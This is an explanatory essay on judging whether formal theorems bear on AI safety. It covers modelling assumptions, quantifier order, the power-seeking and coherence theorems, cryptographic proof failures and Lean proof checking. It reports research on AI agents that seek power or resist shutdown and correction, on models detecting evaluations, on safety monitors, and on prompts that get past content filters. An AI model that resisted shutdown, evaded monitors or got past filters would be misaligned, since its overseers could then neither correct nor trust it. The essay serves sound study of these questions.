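# How to judge whether a formal theorem bears on AI safety

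## What a theorem can say about a real AI system

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers test a system, look for bad behaviour and train it again. Other evidence comes from theorems that researchers prove about a simplified description of an AI system, its surroundings and what counts as harm. Some of these theorems support the claim that a certain design would be safe, and others support the claim that no design could be.

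A theorem is a claim that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. The assumptions are all the conditions the theorem needs, whether they are stated outright or built into the definitions. A correct proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a particular chatbot or robot. Judging whether they do requires a modelling claim, which links the objects in the theorem to the particular things in the world they stand for. Modelling claims are not part of the mathematics, so they need evidence other than proof.

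### A robot with two rules

Suppose a warehouse robot starts each round with its battery either full or low, then either delivers a parcel or recharges. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, such as "deliver when the battery is full, recharge when it is low". A reward function defines what the agent should maximise by assigning numbers to outcomes. The owner might assign 1 to a delivered parcel, 0 to a round of recharging and −10 to running out of power in an aisle. A policy of always delivering then earns 1 in the first round and loses 10 once the battery runs out.

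If a full battery always lasts one delivery, a robot with the first policy never runs out of power in an aisle. This small theorem holds because the robot enters the aisles only on a full battery. The proof is correct, but the real robot may still stop in an aisle. Batteries age, so the assumption may fail after a year. The gauge may show "full" when the battery is not, in which case "full" on the gauge does not mean what it means in the theorem. And an owner who wanted a safe robot probably also cared about collisions with staff, which the theorem does not cover.

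How far anyone can check a modelling claim depends on how much it covers. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way to oversee AI, holds that nobody can find out whether the universe is the kind of structure that theorems about the limits of proof and computation describe. Most modelling claims are more modest, such as the claim that a battery gauge shows the charge remaining, which an engineer can test.

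### Guarantees and impossibility theorems

The robot theorem is a guarantee, meaning a theorem that a system meeting stated conditions will have a stated good property. An impossibility theorem, which physicists call a no-go theorem, is a theorem that nothing meeting stated conditions can have a stated set of properties. For example, suppose that every delivery uses a fixed amount of charge, and that the warehouse robot regains charge only by spending a round at the charger. Then no policy can deliver in every round forever without running out of power. Warehouse robots can still be reliable. The owner can accept fewer deliveries, or have staff swap the battery between rounds, which breaks the assumption that the robot regains charge only at the charger.

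Guarantees for AI systems are more elaborate, but they have the same conditional form. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a program, the Predictor, that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor's own estimate of the resulting harm is too high. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it would cause some specified harm, above a set threshold, even behind the guardrail. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

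probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

We can sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training score, before training starts to favour some over others. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100 (both figures are invented), the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

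The proof establishes the inequality, but it does not show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues mostly give plausibility arguments for that. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in the training signal favours such coordination. They also acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. The guarantee measures harm against the best estimate that the data support, which may itself be wrong.

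Impossibility theorems vary a good deal in how strong their modelling claims need to be. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title, but a rulebook that misses some safe programs might still certify all the programs that a company wants to run. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) draws a far broader conclusion, that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the sense that engineers use. It offers proofs that real-world safety rules hold more information than any feasible neural network can store, and that optimising a system for capability works against its safety, and it bases its conclusion on these and related results. For the proofs to support a conclusion about all real systems, their formal rules and networks have to match all real ones in the respects that matter.

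### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case result concerns the hardest possible instance, which may be rare or never occur in practice. A worst-case guarantee is strong because it also covers every easier instance. If a full battery lasts the longest route with the heaviest parcel, it lasts every route. But an impossibility theorem about the worst case can be quite weak. A proof that no planning program works quickly in every warehouse needs only one family of very awkward warehouses, which perhaps nobody will build.

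The simplex method, a standard procedure for problems such as allocating goods or scheduling work, shows how wide the gap between worst-case and practical performance can be. Mathematicians have constructed problems on which it takes exponentially long, but it runs fast on the problems people use it for. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later explained this by showing that the hard problems are so isolated that a little random noise in the input makes them easy.

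Typical-case results avoid this problem but require an assumption about which cases are typical, which can be hard to justify for a system that will be used in new settings. It is even harder to justify when people deliberately search for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, because inputs that would almost never come up by chance may then appear every day.

### How doubts combine

Several doubts about a theorem can together remove much of its support for a practical claim, even if none of them looks fatal alone. Suppose the proof is correct with probability 0.95. If it is correct, the assumptions hold for the system in question with probability 0.7. If both are true, the formal conclusion means what readers want it to mean with probability 0.8. The theorem then supports its practical claim with probability 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.53.

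The multiplication works because each probability is conditional on the earlier successes. Often a reader has only the three separate failure chances, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2, and doesn't know how they depend on each other. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so they add up to 0.55 and the chance that nothing fails is 0.45. In the best case the two smaller failures happen only when the assumptions also fail, and that chance is 0.7.

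Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the same problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. The expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound, whereas the public wants to know P(X):

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Even a report that a catastrophe is impossible leaves some risk, because its argument could be flawed too. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into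 three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Of these, only checking the calculations closely resembles checking a proof.

When a check fails, the theorem no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. If someone finds a hole in a proof that a design is safe, the reader has to judge the design's safety from the other evidence. Likewise, a flaw in an impossibility proof does not show that the thing can be built. The formula accounts for this possibility. Suppose the theorem's support holds with the 0.53 probability from above, and a reader would still give the system a 0.6 chance of being safe without that support. The overall probability of safety is then 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.6, or about 0.81.

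Many safety theorems amount to "X implies that the system is safe". The probability of safety is then at least the probability of X, which helps only if X is more certain than safety already was. A reader who gives a system a 0.6 chance of being safe gains very little from a theorem whose X has a probability of 0.3. But if X were Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, the theorem would be very useful even without a proof of the conjecture, because the numerical evidence for it is so strong. Since X implies safety, someone with good independent reasons to think the system unsafe should also become more doubtful about X.

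### Whether safety theorems are worth seeking

Researchers disagree about how much effort this work deserves. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) that provably meets requirements humans specify. They called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is.

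The best argument for theorems is that, when their assumptions hold, they cover every input, including those nobody thought to test, and may cover systems nobody has built yet. This matters most if the first serious failure could be irreversible. A proof adds less where developers can release a system, watch it and repair it, because they learn quickly from experience. Testing may also be getting weaker. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who was an early developer of the proof checker Lean, warns that models now detect evaluations so well that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints. This is a reason to distrust tests, but it does not show that theorems can replace them.

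Sceptics worry that a theorem may depend on assumptions that nobody thought to state and that are false in the real world. For example, an engineer might prove that a bridge will stand under a steady load, without considering that small rhythmic pushes can build up into a large swing. The bridge could then fall even though the proof contains no error. Defenders of theory fairly reply that resonance follows from the laws of motion, so an engineer who starts from those laws does not need to have thought of it beforehand. Whether this reply carries over to AI depends largely on whether AI systems and their surroundings have anything like laws of motion to start from.

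Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that a theorem can guarantee how an AI system will affect the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules a prover would need very detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the internal workings of the onboard software and not the landing. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, distinguishes between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees each gap between them as a substantial difficulty. On this view, someone who proves a theorem about a model of the world must still show that the model matches the world.

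*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a safety specification and a world model. It concedes that the guarantees are about the model, but the model does not have to be exact. For example, if the model has an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature, and the real temperature stays below 50, a proof that uses only this bound is safe to rely on. A monitor can compare the running system with the model and switch to a cautious backup when the two diverge. Every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, but in this approach people can read those assumptions.

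This answers part of the objection. Wide bounds protect against errors in quantities the model includes, but not against leaving a quantity out. A monitor helps only if the divergence shows up in something it measures, and early enough to act on. The defence is therefore strongest for narrow, well-understood systems and weakest for open-ended ones.

The largest programme of this kind has narrowed its scope, though not because of sceptics' arguments. Safeguarded AI, which the British research agency ARIA funds, set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models improved faster than expected, which weakened the case for funding specialised ones. Ammann's revised programme thesis,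 *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's applications now focus initially on cybersecurity, where much of what matters is itself software.

Even so, interest in the mathematics is growing. Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman left a mathematics professorship to join OpenAI's safety team, according to mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026). In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), Tsimerman calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation rigorously. Roth's graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers impossibility theorems and guarantees alongside "assumption audits".

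Strong AI provers now exist, and they leave people with the job of judging what a theorem means. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* had urged researchers to agree on formal definitions and prepare lists of questions before such provers arrived. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proving scales up. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses Lean to check algorithms for machine-learning systems, reports from practice that Lean can check a proof against the formal problem statement, but a person must confirm that the statement matches what the field means by it.

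The first thing to check about a theorem is exactly what it claims. The second is whether the notation contains a real proof, and whether that proof is correct. The third is whether the assumptions hold for the system in question. The last is whether the quantities in the result are large or small enough to matter in practice.

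## Stating exactly what has been proved

Abstracts describe theorems in ordinary words, and ordinary words often suggest more than the definitions behind them. A reader can find out what a theorem actually claims in five steps, none of which requires following the proof:

1. Copy out the formal statement, together with its conditions and the definitions it uses.
2. Replace each loaded word, such as "safe", "power", "aligned" or "tends to", with its definition.
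3. Mark every "for all" and every "there exists", and note the order they come in.
4. Restate the result in plain words, leaving the loaded words out.
5. Compare the restatement with the abstract, and with what other people cite the theorem for.

The biggest change in restating a theorem often comes from replacing loaded words, such as "safe", with the paper's definitions. If a paper defines a "safe" chatbot as one that never outputs a phrase from a fixed list, its theorem about safe chatbots is a theorem about avoiding those phrases.

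### For all, there exists, and most

Changing the order of the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" changes a claim. Suppose a researcher proves that for every content filter there exists a prompt that gets past it. This does not show that there exists a single prompt that gets past every filter. If only the first claim is true, an attacker has to search again each time a company changes its filter, whereas a prompt that gets past every filter has to be found only once.

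Confusing the order of quantifiers can also make a guarantee look stronger than it is. "For every task there exists a policy that does it safely" is not much use to a company that has to release one policy for all tasks. The company needs "there exists a policy that does every task safely", which is much harder to prove.

The word "any" is especially easy to misread in negative results. "The method cannot handle any program" can mean that it fails on every program, or only that it fails on at least one, in which case it may still handle the program in question.

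"Most" and "tends to" are also quantifiers, but their meaning depends on how cases are counted. For example, the claim that most programs work is true if we count the programs people run, but false if we count random strings of characters. So a claim about "most AI systems" is incomplete until the reader knows which systems were counted and how much weight each one got.

### The power-seeking theorems

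Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an intelligent agent reasons to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to formalize part of this idea. According to the abstract, in environments with certain symmetries, "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power". Nearly every word in that phrase has a technical meaning.

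The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. The agent always knows which state it is in. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. Values near 1 describe a far-sighted agent. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a higher expected total discounted reward.

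Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V(s, R) is the highest total the agent can expect from state s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it cannot control. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much power.

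An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads down a corridor to outcome A. The right branch leads to a junction, where the agent can choose B or C. Each outcome lasts forever, and only the outcomes carry rewards. If we draw the three rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Going right therefore seeks power. The agent is alone, so power here means having useful options, not control over people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, policies that seek power in this sense take power from others.

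These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If we knew that only A carried a reward, the corridor would have more power than the junction. To avoid relying on one choice of rewards, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of these arrangements give the junction more power.

For example, suppose the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to outcomes A, B and C. There are six possible orderings, and each outcome gets the 3 in two of them. The best outcome is therefore behind the right branch in four of the six orderings.

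The proof of the general result swaps the rewards of A and B in every ordering. Each ordering that favoured left now favours right, and no two orderings turn into the same one, so the orderings that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. The same argument works whenever the possibilities behind one action contain a copy of the possibilities behind the other, with the states relabelled.

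"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English. It requires only that, for every reward function, at least as many shufflings favour right as favour left, so a tie is enough. Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse claim fails when the right branch has extra options that could be worth having. But the reverse claim also covers every reward function, so its failure means only that more shufflings favour right than left for at least one set of rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3. If every outcome has the same reward, all the shufflings are identical and the two branches tie.

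The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The model treats shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. The result applies to any finite environment that the agent can fully observe and in which it could either end up shut down or settle permanently in some other state. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings make it strictly better to end up elsewhere as make it strictly better to end up shut down.

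The majority can be far larger than this minimum. If the agent could settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown, and all the rewards differ, then shutdown is best in only one shuffling in 1,000. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man without its usual score. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of ways for the game to continue in the long run, so most shufflings favour staying alive.

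### From shuffled rewards to trained systems

This restatement is about optimal policies for shuffled rewards, whereas several later descriptions are about what AI systems will probably do. In the abstract of a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that the theorems suggest "the agent would very probably resist correction". According to the blurb for the TDS podcast episode *Will powerful AIs tend to seek power?*, it is starting to look as if people should expect highly capable AI systems to seek power "by default".

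The theorem supports "very probably" only if we treat the shufflings as roughly equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, which is a reasonable worry but not part of the theorem.

We would also have to assume that real systems behave like optimal policies. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to a range of decision-makers that are not optimal, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The fork shows why this is possible. An agent that always chose the *worst* outcome would also go right in 4 of the 6 orderings,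 because the swap works just as well for it. The later result therefore assumes much less about the agent. But it still counts over possible settings of the agent's goals, so applying it to real systems requires a reason to think that real training resembles a random draw from those settings.

The optimal action is not always the one that gives an agent more power. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner corrected an earlier interpretation after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with it. Suppose college leads to a choice of two careers, while trade school leads to a third career and also leaves college open for later. Going to trade school first gives you more power, since all three careers remain possible. But if each career is equally likely to be your favourite, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three. In a similar environment in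 an appendix to the 2021 paper, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time.

Turner has since become much more critical of this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote of having misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and listed both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. One reason is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but in modern reinforcement learning the reward mainly controls how strongly each training example changes the network. A network trained with a reward may therefore not come to aim at it.

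The other part is that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict the results of training. The essay quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from examples. A network that generalises must give the correct answers to new problems, while one that has only memorised the examples could give almost any answers, so nearly all the functions that fit the examples are useless on new problems. If counting were a good guide, training should produce one of these useless functions, but in practice networks do learn to add.

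This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, but it does not show that trained systems will avoid seeking power. Turner's essay is mainly about language models that get only light further training, and it sets aside systems that developers train to act autonomously. When a reader asked about very long training on outcomes across many environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. Training of that general kind has since become much more common.

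### What critics and defenders still accept

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, starts by assuming that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants, which is the assumption most favourable to instrumental convergence. Gallow calls the agent Sia and draws its desires at random. The draw favours no possible world in advance, and learning how much Sia wants one world reveals nothing about how much it wants the others. Sia can also care about how it reaches an outcome. Gallow notes that many formal treatments, including the one by Turner and colleagues, use coarser descriptions of the world that leave out such details.

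In any one-off decision, these random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. But when there are more than two acts, or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's games, Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. Sia will very probably wait, because only one of its many possible plans takes the first prize. This game has the same structure as the fork, with more branches, so Gallow does not dispute the basic mathematics.

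Gallow disagrees that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The roulette branch offers more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to choose it if its desires are random. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's own intelligence.

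Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few people devote their lives to getting it, since the attempt takes years and usually fails. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

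Gallow found preserving desires the most plausible of the means on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that one in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Defenders now make a narrower claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is important truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but concedes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea can't be used to predict what the agent will do. The idea is more useful for prediction when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) builds on Gallow's work and concludes that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about the agents, possibly including technical ones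 about their architecture.

The remaining claim is conditional. If a system competently pursued some arbitrary goal far into the future, shutting it down would often interfere with that goal. This is a good reason to look for resistance to shutdown, but judging how likely the condition is to hold requires evidence about training, which the theorems do not provide.

### Do coherence theorems show that advanced agents maximise utility?

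The power-seeking theorems at least exist in the form that people cite, whereas people disagree about whether any theorem has the content attributed to "coherence theorems".

The expected utility of a choice is the average of how good its possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. Many writers on AI safety have argued that an agent must either behave as if it maximised expected utility or risk losing things it values for nothing in return. They argue that advanced agents will avoid such losses, and so will maximise expected utility. They often conclude that advanced agents will pursue goals single-mindedly and resist being shut down.

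The best-known theorem in this area is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. The theorem is that some utility function matches all the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms:

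- **Completeness:** for all lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity:** for all X, Y and Z, if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** for all X, Y and Z, if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
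- **Continuity:** for all X, Y and Z, if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

The order of the quantifiers also matters here. A single utility function has to give the right answer for every pair of lotteries, whereas finding a different function for each pair would be easy. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate utilities or contain a utility function. Most importantly, it does not show that an agent that violates the axioms loses anything. To use the theorem in the argument above, we need a separate reason to think that advanced agents satisfy the axioms.

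Elliott Thornley makes this objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which reviews the theorems people usually cite. Savage's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, starts from axioms about preferences. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs about probabilities. The complete class theorem connects avoiding inferior strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

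Thornley concentrates on completeness, which an agent can violate even though it always has to choose something. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose it is offered a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and completeness fails.

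The usual argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. If the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, it might swap them for the album, since it has no preference between the two. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave it a dollar poorer than when it started.

Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This never goes against its preferences, because it did not prefer the egg to the album. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it remembers what it turned down, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can foresee its own later choices. Money-pump arguments for the other three axioms do not supply the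 missing support for completeness, since the most careful versions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume it.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 power-seeking paper, objected that every theorem has assumptions, and wrote a small coherence theorem in a comment to show that such theorems exist. Shah's agent names a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and the theorem assumes that no round trip ever costs it money overall. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then someone would have to pay the agent to move from 3 back to 1. Otherwise, the round trip would be a money pump.

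As Shah pointed out, this theorem also assumes completeness, although none of its stated conditions mentions it. The assumption is in the definition of the agent, which gives a price for every pair of worlds and so rules out gaps in the agent's preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it only rules out preferences that go in circles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility.

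By the end of the exchange, the two agreed that no theorem they discussed shows that an agent maximises expected utility just because it avoids inferior strategies. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Shah thinks an English summary cannot list every assumption, though it should mention any important one that limits where the theorem applies. Completeness seems to be such an assumption, because the conclusion about advanced agents fails without it. Shah also thinks that coherence theorems alone cannot establish the case for AI risk, which needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals.

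Other replies keep part of the original claim. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, gives a theorem for a world without chance, where values depend only on the state at some final time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a pressure may be weak or outweighed by others, so this conclusion fits the mathematics better than a claim about what advanced agents must do.

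The missing axiom could matter for AI design. A useful agent has to prefer some plans to others, so suppose it prefers a good plan to a mediocre one. Thornley points out that if its preferences are complete and transitive, it must also have a preference between being shut down and at least one of the plans. For example, if it is indifferent between shutdown and the mediocre plan, it must prefer the good plan to shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap could prefer the good plan to the mediocre one and still have no preference between shutdown and either plan.

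## Checking that the proof is correct

A reader who knows exactly what a theorem claims still has to find out whether the proof establishes it. Few readers or referees check every line of a forty-page proof. But some quick tests can expose a bad proof, and computers can now check many proofs that are too long for people.

### Tests that do not require redoing the proof

Many errors show up in the smallest cases. An old classroom puzzle "proves" that all the robots in any fleet have the same battery level. This is true of a fleet of one. In a larger fleet, if one robot leaves the room, the others form a smaller fleet, so by the previous case they match. If that robot returns and a different one leaves, the robots in the room match again. The two groups overlap, so the whole fleet matches. But the groups overlap only if the fleet has three or more robots. With two, each group contains only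 one robot, so the step from one robot to two fails, and every later step depends on it.

A reader can also look for a counterexample. If the theorem is about finite objects, a short program can generate thousands of small ones and test the claim on each. This is worth doing even if the theorem also covers enormous systems, because false general claims often fail on small examples. The claim that an optimal agent always takes the action that leads to more power fails in the college and trade school example, which has only three careers.

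Another test is to find the line where the proof uses each assumption. If the proof never uses an assumption, either the theorem does not need it or the proof contains a mistake. The warehouse robot theorem needs the assumption that a full battery always lasts one delivery, because without it the robot can stop in an aisle. A proof that never used this assumption would also apply to a robot with a worn-out battery, so it would be wrong.

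One way to check a proof is to ask whether the same argument would prove something known to be false. Suppose someone argues that people can never check the work of a system that finds answers no person could find. The same reasoning would show that people can't check a claim that two large numbers multiply to give a certain 600-digit number. But they can check it with one multiplication, even though finding the two numbers may be impossibly slow. The reasoning must therefore contain a mistake, even if the reader has not yet found it.

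Failing even one of these tests refutes a proof, but a proof that passes them all may still be wrong.

### Two security proofs that experts believed

Errors in cryptographic security proofs can survive expert review for a long time, even though many experts have strong reasons to look for them. These proofs resemble AI safety proofs because they define an attacker and a kind of harm, then show that the attacker cannot cause that harm.

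Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published the encryption scheme OAEP in 1994, with a security proof. OAEP scrambles a message with random data, then applies a function, such as RSA, that is hard to reverse without a secret key. Cryptographers widely believed that the proof covered even an attacker who sees an encrypted message and can then obtain the decryption of any other encrypted message. The scheme became part of industry standards.

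The proof relied on the idea that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside it. If so, an attacker learns nothing new from decryptions. In 2001 Victor Shoup pointed out that the definition behind this idea covered only attackers who make ciphertexts from scratch. An attacker who has seen someone else's ciphertext might be able to change it into a new valid one without knowing what it contains.

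Shoup then showed that the argument does not work for every function that is hard to reverse, as it was supposed to. OAEP's scrambling produces two pieces. Shoup described a hypothetical function that leaves the first piece readable and hides the second, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden piece. This function is still hard to reverse, but an attacker can change the first piece, adjust the second to match, and obtain a valid encryption of a slightly altered message. The decryption of the altered message then reveals the original. Other researchers soon used a special property of RSA to prove that OAEP is secure when used with RSA, which was the most important case in practice.

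OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages, fared worse. Rogaway published it in 2004, again with a security proof, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who had seen the encryption of one suitably chosen message could forge another that the receiver would accept. Within weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata extended the attack to reading encrypted messages.

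OCB2 divides a message into blocks and combines each block with a secret mask. It applies the mask both before and after encryption for every block except the last, where it applies the mask only before. The security proof relied on a correct theorem about masked encryption, which requires each mask to be used in only one of these two ways. An honest sender never breaks this rule, because every message gets fresh masks. But an attacker can send the receiver a shortened version of an old message. The receiver then treats a middle block of the old message as the last block and uses its mask in the other way. This breaks the theorem's condition, so the proof was wrong to apply the theorem here.

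The OAEP gap lasted about seven years and the OCB2 error fourteen. Both are famous failures, so we can't infer from them what share of security proofs are wrong. But they show that years of acceptance by experts are weaker evidence than they seem, particularly if few of those experts have reread the proof. Separately, a correct security proof can fail in practice if its model leaves out an attack.

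### What a proof checker guarantees

In a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, statement and proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. As Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, given the axioms and assumptions used. In a Lean version of the OCB2 proof, the kernel would have rejected the step that used the theorem without showing that its condition held.

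Authors can leave a step unfinished by writing "sorry" in its place, and they can add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A reader can detect both by using Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a normal proof depends on at most three standard axioms. An unfinished step appears in the list as an extra axiom. If the list contains an axiom that the author added, such as "the monitor detects every attack", the proof supports the theorem only if that axiom is true.

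The manual recommends stricter checks for proofs that may have been written to mislead, and it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed among them. For these proofs, someone the reader trusts should write the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool called Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. De Moura traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program, in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's developers fixed their bug an hour after receiving a report that isolated it, and nanoda's had been fixed a week earlier.

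In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against relying on independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives some counterexamples. An OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Lean now also comes with a checker called con-leche, which has its own proof of consistency. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that this proof assumes a standard form of set theory is consistent, and that the compiler used to build con-leche could still have bugs. A translation into another programming language reduces the risk from compiler bugs. Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) of not having seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to.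 If a theorem passes several current checkers, its statement or definitions are therefore much more likely to be misleading than its proof is to contain a faulty step.

### A checked theorem about nothing

The following theorem passes Lean's check:

```
theorem robot_never_collides
    (charge collisions : Nat)
    (ready : 20 ≤ charge)
    (small_battery : charge ≤ 10) :
    collisions = 0 := by
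  omega
```

The theorem is about two whole numbers, a robot's charge and its number of collisions. Its hypotheses are that the charge is at least 20 and that the charge is at most 10, and its conclusion is that there are no collisions. The last line of the proof calls a standard procedure for whole-number arithmetic.

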